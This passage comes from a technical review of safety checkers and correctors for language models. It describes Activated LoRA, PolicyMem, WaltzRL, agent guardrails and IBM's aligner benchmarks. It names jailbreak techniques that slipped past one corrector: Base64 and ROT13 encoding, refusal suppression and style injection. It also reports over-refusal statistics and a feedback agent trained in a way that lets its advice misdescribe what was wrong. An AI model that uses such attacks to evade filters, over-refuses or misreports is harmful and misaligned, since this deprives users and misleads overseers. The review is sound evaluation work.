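> LoRA: K = X(W + Δ) for every token
>
> Activated LoRA: K = XW before the trigger, and K = X(W + Δ) from the trigger onwards

The values follow the same pattern. Before the trigger, the adapted model is identical to the base model, so it can reuse all the stored vectors. The work needed to produce a verdict's first token grows with T × n, where T is the length of the stored conversation and n is the number of new tokens. With ordinary LoRA, it grows with (T + n)². For a 2,000-token conversation and a 10-token trigger, T × n is 20,000 and (T + n)² is about 4 million.

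In practice, the speedup is smaller than that ratio suggests. Greenewald and colleagues timed adapters that wrote 16 tokens about a 256-token answer, using seven models with up to 14 billion parameters. The adapter step was 2 to 7 times faster than with LoRA for 250-token prompts, and over 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts.

In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) then built the method into vLLM, widely used software for running language models. They measured speed-ups of up to 58 times with 65,000-token prompts, but the benefit fell when heavy traffic filled the memory and vLLM overwrote stored vectors. They used random adapters and prompts, so these tests measure only speed.

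A checker probably gains more from this than a corrector. Most of the saving comes from not rereading the conversation, and a checker then has to write only a few tokens for its verdict, while a corrector may have to write hundreds. The base model also has to read the corrected text before the next turn, because it cannot reuse the vectors that the corrector stored while writing.

Activated LoRA was nearly as accurate as LoRA. Across seven general tasks and four models, it scored 0.6 points lower on average, well within the noise. In a test of jailbreak detection, it caught 86.3% of attacks and LoRA caught 89.8%, so it missed about a third more attacks. Their false-positive rates were 1.3% and 1.1%. Li and colleagues also report that Activated LoRA did slightly worse on complex tasks, such as those with longer outputs, and correction could be one of these.

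### A router and six correctors

In September 2026, Campbell and colleagues, at IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a system that uses Activated LoRA for both jobs. The base model is Granite 3.3, with either two or eight billion parameters. After the model writes a response, a trigger switches on the router, an adapter that classifies any harm in it. The six harm types are profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and a general category called "harm". The software then replaces the router's trigger with the matching corrector's, and the corrector rewrites the response. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the original response.

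The researchers trained the correctors on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, treating the safe one as the correction. The safe answer was usually written separately, not edited from the unsafe one, so the training did little to teach the correctors to preserve useful parts of the original. In one HarmfulQA example, the user says only that they have a question about psychology. The unsafe answer begins to explain how to manipulate someone, and the safe answer asks what the user wants to know.

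The router's F1, averaged over the harm types, was above 80% on BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA. Even the two-billion-parameter version did at least as well as the prompted models the researchers compared it with, including one six times its size. But Granite Guardian supplied the labels, so the F1 measures how well the router matches that guard model's labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers also built every example around a response the original dataset had marked as harmful. The score therefore mainly measures whether the router identifies the type of harm, and gives little indication of how often it would flag a safe response.

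Campbell and colleagues also tried training the router and the correctors together, using the sum of their losses:

> L = r(ω) + q(θ)

Here r is the router's classification loss, which depends only on its weights ω, and q is the correctors' loss in predicting the safe answers, which depends only on their weights θ. The router therefore gets no signal about whether its choice led to a good correction. As one would expect, joint training did not improve routing. For it to help, the quality of the correction would have to affect the checker's training, as it does in WaltzRL, which the next section covers.

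The table shows how often Llama 70B, acting as judge, chose the corrected response over the original. Each figure is a simple average over the six harm types. The first column is for Granite without adapters, and the last is for the full system with the router trained separately.

| Dataset and model size | Untrained Granite (%) | Correctors without router (%) | Router and correctors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
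| SafeRLHF, 2B | 98.7 | 98.7 | 91.3 |
| SafeRLHF, 8B | 98.5 | 98.7 | 87.8 |
| HarmfulQA, 2B | 99.3 | 98.7 | 96.7 |
| HarmfulQA, 8B | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| BeaverTails, 2B | – | 96.3 | 85.2 |
| BeaverTails, 8B | – | 95.2 | 79.0 |

The trained correctors did about as well as untrained Granite, so the specialised training had no clear benefit. With scores this close to 100%, though, a benefit would have been hard to detect. The judges compared the two responses on a single type of harm, and the originals were mostly harmful, so even a plain refusal would probably have won most comparisons. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that a corrector focused on one kind of harm may not keep the response relevant to the prompt.

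Adding the router lowered every score. Some of the drop probably comes from responses sent to the wrong corrector. A second judge found smaller drops on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails and none on HarmfulQA, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The router also sends each response to only one corrector. The landlord's message is both a threat of violence and an unethical way to remove a tenant, and a corrector trained on only one of these problems may leave the other in place. Ngweta and colleagues' system can run several correctors in turn and re-score the response between them.

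Campbell and colleagues expect their system to be 7 to 20 times faster than one built with ordinary LoRA, but that range comes from Greenewald and colleagues' tests. Campbell and colleagues compared Activated LoRA with ordinary LoRA in five-turn conversations, using the two-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card. The delay before the first token stayed constant with Activated LoRA, while with ordinary LoRA it grew as the conversation got longer.

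The system still keeps the two jobs largely independent. To add a harm type, a developer trains a new corrector and briefly retrains the router, without changing the base model or the other correctors. By contrast, training granite-aligner further on corrections could also change its verdicts.

### Letting the checker set the strength of alignment

In the systems described so far, the corrector starts only when there is a response or a draft to judge. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an Apple system whose checker influences the response as the model writes it. The adapters run alongside the base model and read its internal activations without changing them.

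A language model chooses each token by giving every possible next token a score. Krishna and colleagues train an alignment adapter to produce its own scores, which favour safer text, and combine the two sets:

> probabilities of the next token = softmax[λ × base model's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores]

Softmax is the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. When λ is 1, the text follows the base model's scores alone, and when λ is 0, it follows the adapter's. A second adapter classifies the request, leaving λ at 1 if the request is safe and lowering it if it is unsafe. Krishna and colleagues switched λ between two values, but it could vary gradually with the classifier's score, so that a borderline request led to a mild adjustment.

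This avoids writing a response twice, but the classifier that sets λ reads only the request. The system is therefore not a post-hoc pipeline and cannot react to harm that appears only in the response.

Krishna and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B, a model without specific safety training. They used StrongREJECT to measure how much the model helped with harmful requests and MT-Bench to measure the quality of its ordinary conversation.

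| Method | Reduction in StrongREJECT score (%) | MT-Bench score kept (%) | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning with LoRA | 93 | 90 | None |
| Small adapter, always on, best setting | 45 | 91 | Under 1% |
| Small adapter, switched on by classifier | 93 | 98 | Under 2% |
| Larger adapter, always on | 86 | 92 | About 6% |
| Larger adapter, switched on by classifier | 83 | No discernible loss | Under 8% |

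The small adapter shows why a gate can be useful. With the adapter at full strength, the model wrote poor answers, so leaving it on all the time sharply lowered the MT-Bench score. With the classifier as a gate, the adapter could run at full strength on requests that looked unsafe and stay off for the rest.

But its 93% reduction may overstate how much safety improved, because a model that responds to a dangerous request with muddled text also scores low on StrongREJECT. The larger adapter, which copies and retrains the base model's last two layers, keeps more of the model's writing ability, so its results are better evidence that safety improved. MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would switch on for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

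### Lower cost and shared blind spots

Sharing a base model can improve a checker as well as reduce the computation it needs. In another test, Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers on responses. On BeaverTails, a classifier that read the base model's activations had an AUC of 0.93 and added under 1% to the computation. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful response above a random safe one.) A separate guard of similar size reached 0.90. The gap was much wider for spotting false statements in summaries, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.61 respectively.

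Krishna and colleagues also trained a separate guard as large as the base model, which doubled the computation. It scored 0.91 on BeaverTails and 0.89 on the summaries, about the same as the shared classifier. They caution that they may not have found the best way to train this larger guard for BeaverTails, so the result doesn't show that sharing is more accurate than a full-sized separate model.

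A shared checker may do worst when the base model has already gone wrong, which is when checking matters most, and these averages could also hide that weakness. If a jailbreak presents the landlord's threat as dialogue for a play, the base model's activations may represent it as fiction, and an adapter that reads those activations may then classify it as fiction too. A separate guard would form its own representation of the text, but it could still make the same mistake, since different models' errors also overlap.

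None of these tests measures how often a shared checker and its base model fail together. An operator could estimate this by running a separate guard on a random sample of the responses that the shared checker passed and having people review any that the guard flags. Checking 2% of traffic would cost far less than running two models on every response, and the operator could use the results to judge whether the savings from sharing a model were worth the harmful responses that the checker missed.

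## Passing the checker's reasons to the corrector, and training the two together

When a checker labels the landlord's message only as "unsafe", the corrector has to work out which rule the message broke, which words broke it, and what it can keep. JudiAct recorded its findings before choosing an action, but didn't pass them to its revision step. Three recent systems pass the checker's findings to the corrector, and one of them also trains the two together.

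### PolicyMem: naming the broken policies

Bei and colleagues built PolicyMem around a store of written policies, such as a ban on threats of violence. The system converts each policy into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space. It also converts the request and response, taken together, into a single vector of length 1 in the same space, and measures how much of that vector lies along each policy's directions:

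> e_p = ‖U_pᵀ z‖²

Here z is the vector for the request and response, U_p holds the eight directions for policy p, and e_p is the policy's score, from 0 to 1. A high score suggests that the response breaks that policy. The pipeline then works in five steps:

1. The checker scores the response against every policy and reduces the scores to seven numbers, including the highest score and the average. These numbers determine the verdict.
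2. If the verdict is "safe", the user gets the response unchanged.
3. If it is "unsafe", the rewriter receives the request, the response and the written descriptions of the highest-scoring policies.
4. The same checker scores the rewrite. If the verdict is still "unsafe", the rewriter tries again with the policies that now score highest.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, the user gets a fixed refusal.

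The landlord's message might score high on the policies against threats and against illegal acts. If the first rewrite dropped "I know where you work" but kept the Sunday deadline, the checker might list only the policy against illegal acts in the next round. Listing several policies is useful because unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF break two on average.

The verdict stage takes only the seven policy scores as input, not the text, so every verdict is based on those scores. This is an advantage over a language model that explains its verdict in words, since the explanation may not have affected the verdict. PolicyMem can also estimate where the harm lies by hiding parts of the response, much as LLaDA-Guard does, but the rewriter receives only the policies, not the location.

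PolicyMem usually names the right policies. Bei and colleagues measured this with mean average precision, which is 1 when the violated policies always rank first. PolicyMem averaged 0.86 over five datasets, compared with 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job.

PolicyMem is better at detecting violations of new policies than at identifying which policy was violated. When Bei and colleagues added the policies from the Aegis 2.0 dataset without any labelled examples, detection reached 92% of the level of a checker trained on them, but mean average precision for identifying the policies was only 0.27. Fifty examples per policy raised that precision to 93% of the trained level. Just after a policy change, PolicyMem may therefore flag the right responses but send the rewriter the wrong policies.

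Bei and colleagues tested the rewriter by having it rewrite each flagged response once. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.2, scored the rewrites from 1 to 4, and a rewrite counted as a success if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied.

| Rewriter | Safety | Legitimate information kept | Helpfulness | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted only | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8 |
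| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with PolicyMem's checker | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8 |

PolicyMem's rewriter scored almost perfectly on safety, so most of its failed rewrites must have lost legitimate information or given too little help. Its lead over the version taught by GPT-4o came almost entirely from its higher safety score.

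The table doesn't show how much the policy descriptions helped, because Bei and colleagues report no run of the rewriter without the descriptions. The training alone might account for the improvement.

### RAIL Guard: scores as feedback

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) passes scores to the corrector instead of policies. It rates each response from 0 to 10 on fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. In its more thorough mode, a language model also lists problems and suggests improvements for each. When a response scores too low, a model rewrites it using this feedback, and RAIL Guard scores the new version.

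Verma and colleagues collected 4,276 responses from four commercial models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tried three ways of repairing the 426 that scored below 7 overall, with up to three attempts each. GPT-5.2 rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5.

| Method | Passed (%) | Passed on five dimensions (%) | Average final score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model retries without feedback | 49.1 | 79.8 | 6.72 | 4.74 |
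| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3 | 86.6 | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9 | 96.9 | 7.24 | 3.65 |

The five-dimension column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which between 82% and 93% of all responses failed.

The paper mainly compares 96.9% with 49.1%, but those two methods use different models to write the new version. The first two rows are a better guide to the value of feedback because they use the same model. Feedback raised the pass rate by 11 points, or 7 on the five dimensions, and left the average score and usefulness almost unchanged. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the retries started from scratch while the revisions could build on the original response. The separate model's rewrites passed far more often but were 22% less useful than the originals.

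Little of this concerns harmful content. Only 0.9% of all responses failed on safety, and 175 of the 426 low-scoring responses were answers to coding requests. The same scorer selected the responses, supplied the feedback and judged the results. Its quick and thorough modes correlated at only 0.46, so a different scorer might have given quite different feedback. Verma and colleagues say the scores still need checking against human experts.

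All three authors work at Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the software. They describe it as open source and do not say whether the organisation charges for any part of it, but either way they have an interest in good results. The usefulness ratings came from outside their scoring system, and in those ratings the difference between retrying without feedback and revising with it was not statistically significant.

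### WaltzRL: rewarding advice that works

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to work as a pair. The training signal in their method, WaltzRL, includes whether the checker's findings led to a better rewrite. PolicyMem and RAIL Guard don't train their checkers on this signal. Campbell and colleagues' joint training didn't use it either, and it didn't improve routing.

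The conversation agent answers the user. The feedback agent reads the request and the answer, then writes its reasoning, two true-or-false labels and some advice. The labels record whether the answer is unsafe and whether it is an over-refusal. If either label is true, the conversation agent receives the advice, but not the reasoning or the labels, and revises its answer once. Otherwise the user gets the first answer.

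The feedback agent is therefore the checker, and the conversation agent is both the base model and the corrector. Training changes the conversation agent's weights, so WaltzRL as a whole is not a post-hoc pipeline. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that is a post-hoc pipeline, because it leaves those weights fixed.

The second label lets WaltzRL fix refusals that a checker looking only for harm would miss. In one example, a user asked for legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the conversation agent refused. The advice was to discuss options such as blind trusts in general terms without helping with tax evasion, and the revised answer did so. In another, the conversation agent wrote password-cracking code for a fictional hacker. The advice allowed historical context but not instructions, and the revised answer described the history of the technique and the defences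 against it.

The conversation agent's reward is simple:

> R_c = 1 if the answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, otherwise 0

The feedback agent's reward depends on how much its advice improves that score:

> improvement = R_c(revised answer) − R_c(first answer)
>
> R_f = 0.65 × improvement × labels + 0.25 × labels + 0.1 × format

"Labels" is 1 if both labels are correct and 0 otherwise. The guard model WildGuard classifies harm and refusal. "Format" is 1 if software can read the output. The improvement is zero if there is no revision. Advice that turns an unsafe answer into a good one therefore scores 1.0 if the labels are correct, while correct labels with useless advice score 0.35.

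Training has two stages, each with 10,000 prompts split evenly between jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and harmless requests that sound alarming from OR-Bench. Only the feedback agent learns in the first stage, while both agents learn at every step in the second. For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues also drop the reward's middle term, 0.25 × labels, because most first answers are good by then and they wanted to keep the feedback agent from overfitting to such imbalanced data.

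Without that term, the feedback agent earns no more for leaving a good answer alone than for wrongly flagging it. If it correctly labels a good answer, there is no revision and it earns 0.1. If it wrongly flags the answer, its labels are incorrect, so the improvement term is zero even if the revision makes the answer worse, and it again earns 0.1. Only a general penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages false alarms. This may be why feedback on OR-Bench rose from 30% of answers to 43% with stage two, although the conversation agent had also been learning to answer better. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, the trained pair used feedback on only 6.7% of answers, compared with 42.6% for an untrained pair.

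### How much comes from joint training

The table shows the main comparisons. The unsafe average covers WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT and the harmful prompts in FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety. The over-refusal average covers OR-Bench and the harmless prompts in FORTRESS.

| System (%, lower is better) | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, average | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, average |
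|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 39.0 | 26.5 | 45.3 | 25.7 |
| Llama with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 16.0 | 9.0 | 48.7 | 29.8 |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 13.2 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Conversation agent trained alone, with filter | 7.3 | 5.3 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Untrained pair | 19.4 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama given the true labels in a fixed sentence | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 16.6 |
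| Only the feedback agent trained | 8.1 | 5.1 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

Adding an untrained second model halved both averages. Training only that second model reduced unsafe answers to 5.1%, achieving 94% of the full system's reduction, but over-refusal was slightly higher than with the untrained pair. Training the conversation agent as well reduced unsafe answers by only another 1.4 points but nearly halved over-refusal.

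Much of that last improvement may come simply from training the conversation agent, which over-refused 8.6% of the time when trained alone. Teaching it to use advice seems to have mattered little. In one run, Zhang and colleagues trained it on its first answers but not its revisions, and the pair still gave unsafe answers only 3.7% of the time and over-refused 8.6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues show that training both agents works better than training only one, but they don't report a direct test of whether the two have to learn together. Such a test would train each agent separately and then combine them.

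In the row with true labels, the conversation agent received a fixed sentence telling it to avoid unsafe content or over-refusal, based on the correct labels. This tests whether reasons add anything to a verdict. Zhang and colleagues compare it with WaltzRL, whose conversation agent had extra training. The version that trained only the feedback agent is a fairer comparison, because both systems used the same Llama, without extra training, to write the answers. That version did better on both averages, even though the feedback agents in these tests labelled only about 70% of WildJailbreak answers and 60% of OR-Bench answers correctly. Specific advice seems to have more than made up for the wrong labels.

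Advice was most useful for overturning refusals. On OR-Bench, even advice from the untrained feedback agent left fewer over-refusals than using the true labels (18.3% compared with 28.2%), though it left more unsafe answers on WildJailbreak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an instruction to refuse less looks like a request for risky content, so a model tends not to follow it unless it comes with a reason. A better-worded fixed sentence might narrow the gap.

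WildGuard helped set the rewards and also scored these tests, and the training prompts came from the same collections as two of the benchmarks. On harmful prompts from FORTRESS, which was not used in training, unsafe answers fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, so the protection extends to other attacks. On its harmless prompts, over-refusal fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%, so OR-Bench is still the main evidence that WaltzRL reduces over-refusal.

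The over-refusal score also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. For example, when a user asked for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, the conversation agent first refused. The feedback agent then supplied a sentence about "different perspectives", and the revision expanded it into a balanced overview that didn't really answer the question.

The training barely reduced general ability. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, and scores on difficult science questions fell by one point. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the system might succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack has to get past both agents, but both started as the same model and may share weaknesses.

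### Replacing the reasons with irrelevant text

If feedback works because its content is right, wrong feedback should remove the benefit. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by applying gated correction to the series of actions an agent takes to complete a task, instead of to text. Before the agent acts, a second model call predicts the action's consequences and any policies it would break. If the predicted consequences or violations are serious enough, a gate blocks the action and the agent uses the prediction to propose another, which goes through the same check.

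Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with empty, irrelevant, corrupted or filler text, or reversed their meaning. In another version, they ran each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, so the feedback described what had actually happened. The table gives their reported results for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

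| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Irrelevant text led to a higher safety score than real predictions did, so the improvement in safety can't depend entirely on accurate reasons. But safety here means staying within limits on tools, files and information, and an agent that does very little breaks few of them. Reversed predictions led to the highest safety score and almost no completed work. Real predictions allowed the agent to complete far more of its tasks than irrelevant text did. Similarly, the true labels in the WaltzRL tests prevented most unsafe answers but left many refusals in place. In both studies, a crude signal was enough to make the system more cautious, and specific feedback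 helped it remain useful.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts. The gate receives the feedback after it has been replaced, so a change to the predicted risk can also change which actions the gate blocks. A cleaner test would replace only the explanation and keep every verdict the same.

Results also varied between models. When the predictions were optional advice with no gate, the safety score on office tasks rose by 2.6 points for GPT-5.6-Terra but fell by 3.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. With a gate, the score rose for all four models. On household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model made its own predictions in these runs, so GLM may have predicted badly, used good predictions badly, or both. When Qwen consulted the predictions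 on office tasks, it changed its action 95% of the time, but safety improved only 12.5% of the time by Zhao and colleagues' measure.

Verma and colleagues found little benefit from passing on reasons in their own test of agents. Blocking risky actions reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%. Letting agents revise their plans after a block reduced it to 7.1%, but the further drop was not statistically significant.

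These findings apply only loosely to chat. An agent's mistakes can build up over many steps, so accurate feedback on one action may not prevent a later violation, as in the sandbox results. A chat corrector works on a single finished response, so the feedback describes existing text and doesn't depend on a forecast. A chatbot can also safely end an exchange with a refusal, while an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave files or accounts in a worse state.

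### What joint training gives up

The argument for joint training is that it rewards the answer the user receives. A checker trained only on labels learns to recognise harm, but not to write advice that a particular corrector can use. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward for how much the advice improved the answer with one based only on the quality of the revised answer. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, although over-refusal fell by about one percentage point. Rewarding the improvement was therefore important for safety.

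When the checker and corrector are trained together, an operator learns less from testing the checker alone. Testing a standalone guard on labelled responses gives a fair idea of what it will miss. WaltzRL's feedback agent mislabelled 30% to 40% of the answers on the two main benchmarks, yet the pair performed well, so testing the agent alone would be misleading. Training for useful advice can also make the labels less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded improvement without requiring correct labels, the advice remained useful but label accuracy fell.

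The advice is not a reliable explanation either. The reward depends on whether the next answer improves, so advice can earn it without correctly describing what was wrong. After training, the feedback agent sometimes wrote out sentences for the conversation agent to use. This may be an efficient way to get a good answer, but an auditor can learn little from it about why the feedback agent flagged the first one.

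Agents trained together are also harder to reuse. One Aligner corrected the output of 11 base models, while Zhang and colleagues trained their feedback agent for one conversation agent and left a general-purpose version to future work. An operator who switched to a newer base model would probably need to repeat at least the second stage of training. A policy change would require new labels and further training for both agents, whereas PolicyMem needs a new entry and some examples. If unsafe answers increased after an update, the operator would also find it harder to trace the cause, because both agents would have changed at once.

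Operators can avoid some of these drawbacks by training only the feedback agent. This leaves the base model unchanged, so they can replace the feedback agent without retraining the base model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this approach produced 1.4 points more unsafe answers and 6.6 points more over-refusal than joint training. A service that mainly needs to prevent harmful content might accept those increases, but a sexual health service, whose users often ask harmless questions that sound risky, might prefer joint training.

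## Results on harmful-request benchmarks

Published tests of correctors mostly report how often judges prefer the corrected response or how much harm remains. The same systems can rank in opposite orders on these two measures. IBM Research's August 2025 comparison, by Azmat and colleagues, applied both measures to the same three correctors. One acts on an explicit safety verdict and the other two process every response, so the comparison bears directly on whether a pipeline should check before it corrects.

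### Three correctors and their verdicts

Azmat and colleagues started with three base models without safety training: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. W2s-aligner is the seven-billion-parameter Aligner from Ji and colleagues. Ethical-aligner follows Ngweta and colleagues' method, but Azmat and colleagues describe no inspector in front of it. Its results are therefore evidence about an always-on ethics corrector rather than the gated system Ngweta and colleagues proposed.

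To test detection, the researchers gave each corrector labelled responses. Only granite-aligner outputs a verdict, so for the other two the researchers counted a large enough change to the text as a flag. The table uses BLEU, which measures similarity by the short word sequences two texts share. The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model | Precision, BeaverTails | Recall, BeaverTails | False-positive rate, BeaverTails (%) | False-positive rate, SafeRLHF (%) | False-positive rate, XSTest-response (%) |
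|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-aligner | 0.916 | 0.670 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| W2s-aligner | 0.787 | 0.849 | 31 | 59 | 22 |
| Ethical-aligner | 0.573 | 0.990 | Over 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, prompted | 0.908 | 0.714 | 10 | 27 | 1 |

W2s-aligner was more selective than ethical-aligner, but it still rewrote 31% of the safe BeaverTails responses heavily enough to count as flagging them, or 23% when measured by ROUGE-L. This partly answers the question of how often Aligner leaves a safe answer alone, which Ji and colleagues left open.

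Some of those rewrites may have been improvements, which a similarity score cannot distinguish from damage. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) found a related problem in a chain of email agents. A classifier that used BLEU and similar measures missed 8 of the 19 replies that passed on a planted instruction. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including every one that had correctly quoted a source or reused a template on request. The classifier treated high similarity as a sign of trouble, whereas IBM's tests treated low similarity as one, but both scores measured how much text carried over, not what the text would do.

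Granite-aligner had the lowest recall of the three correctors, but its scores ranked harmful BeaverTails responses above safe ones about as well as a prompted chat model four times its size did (AUCs of 0.873 and 0.875). A lower threshold would therefore have flagged more harmful responses, but also more safe ones.

### Win rates and harm scores

In the correction tests, the base models answered the benchmark questions, the correctors processed the answers, and two panels of judges compared each result with the original. One panel of three language models chose the response free of harmful content, and another of three reward models scored both responses for quality. Each panel decided by majority.

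Azmat and colleagues also used StrongREJECT to grade what the user would receive, from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (maximally harmful). The win rates below are averages over the three base models.

| Measure | No corrector | Granite-aligner | W2s-aligner | Ethical-aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails win rate, language-model judges (%) | – | 99.6 | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| BeaverTails win rate, reward models (%) | – | 98.7 | 92.9 | 48.4 |
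| StrongREJECT score, Llama 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.113 | 0.055 | 0.098 |
| StrongREJECT score, Mistral 7B | 0.390 | 0.142 | 0.026 | 0.102 |
| StrongREJECT score, Granite 3.3 8B | 0.446 | 0.212 | 0.079 | 0.057 |

Granite-aligner had the highest win rate but left the most harm in the outputs with every base model. It reduced the StrongREJECT score by 52% to 64%, compared with 82% to 93% for w2s-aligner. Ethical-aligner won only about half of its reward-model comparisons, but it left less harm than granite-aligner.

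### Which responses the win rate counts

A gate can raise a pipeline's win rate without making users safer if the judges see only the corrected responses. For example, a pipeline that receives 100 harmful responses, flags ten and fixes all ten would have a win rate of 100%, although 90 harmful responses would still reach users. An always-on corrector lacks this advantage because the judges also see its rewrites of difficult cases and of answers that needed no correction.

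The paper says that granite-aligner corrects only the responses it flags, but not whether unflagged responses count toward its win rate. The published percentages suggest that they do not. On XSTest, all twelve win rates reported for w2s-aligner and ethical-aligner match a whole number of responses out of 446. For example, 95.52% is 426 out of 446. None of granite-aligner's win rates below 100% matches a whole number out of 446. Its two win rates for Mistral's answers, 99.67% and 97.37%, both fit a total of 304 responses, and no other total up to 446 fits both. The judges therefore seem to have compared only about two-thirds of these answers, presumably the ones granite-aligner had flagged.

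Recounting wins over all 446 answers would give Granite-aligner 303 (68%) and w2s-aligner 408 (91%), but the comparison would still be unfair because leaving a safe answer alone would count as a loss. StrongREJECT is the better measure here because it scores the answer the user receives, whether or not the corrector ran.

The harm that granite-aligner left is roughly what would be expected from its recall. It missed 33% of the harmful BeaverTails responses, and about 36% of the StrongREJECT score remained with Mistral and 37% with Llama. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the requests differ and StrongREJECT also grades how useful a harmful answer would be. The reduction also varied by category. With Mistral, the score fell from 0.600 to 0.002 for illegal goods, but only from 0.440 to 0.285 for non-violent crime.

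### Disguised requests

The IBM team repeated the StrongREJECT test with four attacks. Two encode the request, in Base64 or in ROT13, a simple letter substitution. The other two add instructions that discourage refusal or dictate a writing style. The table shows the scores averaged over the three base models.

| Form of request | No corrector | Granite-aligner | W2s-aligner | Ethical-aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
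| Direct | 0.380 | 0.156 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| Base64 | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| ROT13 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.052 | 0.014 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.303 | 0.232 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| Style injection | 0.242 | 0.239 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

Each encoding has three scores, one per base model. In five of these six cases, granite-aligner's score equals the uncorrected score to three decimal places, and in the sixth it is 0.143 instead of 0.148. The most likely explanation is that granite-aligner answered "No" and returned the original. This isn't certain, because the paper reports no verdicts for these runs, and a fault in the test software that skipped the corrector would give the same result.

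A "No" would not necessarily have been wrong either. A small model without chat training may fail to decode the request and reply with nonsense, which the grader could still give a small score. With Llama and Mistral, every attack scored lower than the direct requests. These models had no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass, so the attacks mainly made the requests harder to follow.

The plain-language attacks on the Granite base model are better evidence against the gate, because they clearly worked. Refusal suppression raised the uncorrected score to 0.575. Granite-aligner lowered it only to 0.496, and w2s-aligner to 0.086.

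Uncorrected Llama's scores on the five forms of request average 0.164, not 0.121 as the paper states. Granite-aligner, at 0.132, therefore helped slightly, although the printed average suggests it made the scores worse. It did worse than no correction in one case, style injection with Llama, where the score rose from 0.121 to 0.183.

### Model size, training data and judge agreement

These results don't isolate the effect of an explicit verdict. Granite-aligner has two billion parameters and the other correctors have seven billion, so it might have left more harm even without a gate. The correctors were also trained on different data. Aligner's training data included PKU-SafeRLHF, which may have helped w2s-aligner on the related benchmarks, and the paper does not describe granite-aligner's training set. IBM built granite-aligner, so it has an interest in how the model compares. A cleaner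 test would run one corrector on every response, then run it only on the responses that a checker flags.

Simpler methods also did well. On direct requests, the chat-trained Llama scored 0.020 and the chat-trained Granite 0.025, both lower than the corresponding base model scored with any corrector. Mistral's chat version scored 0.665, much worse than its base model. A prompt with four examples of polite refusals lowered the three base models' scores to about 0.016, 0.045 and 0.034, averaged over the harm categories, without a second model. That prompt might also encourage refusals of harmless requests, but the comparison did not test this.

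The judges often disagreed. The paper measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Alpha was 0.28 for the language models and 0.43 for the reward models. Alpha tends to be low when nearly every comparison has the same outcome, because the few exceptions then have a large effect. Granite-aligner's results had some of the lowest alphas for this reason, averaging 0.20 for the language models on BeaverTails. The disagreement is a bigger problem for ethical-aligner, whose win rate was 63% with one panel and 48% with the other.

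### Removing stages from SAFESHIELD

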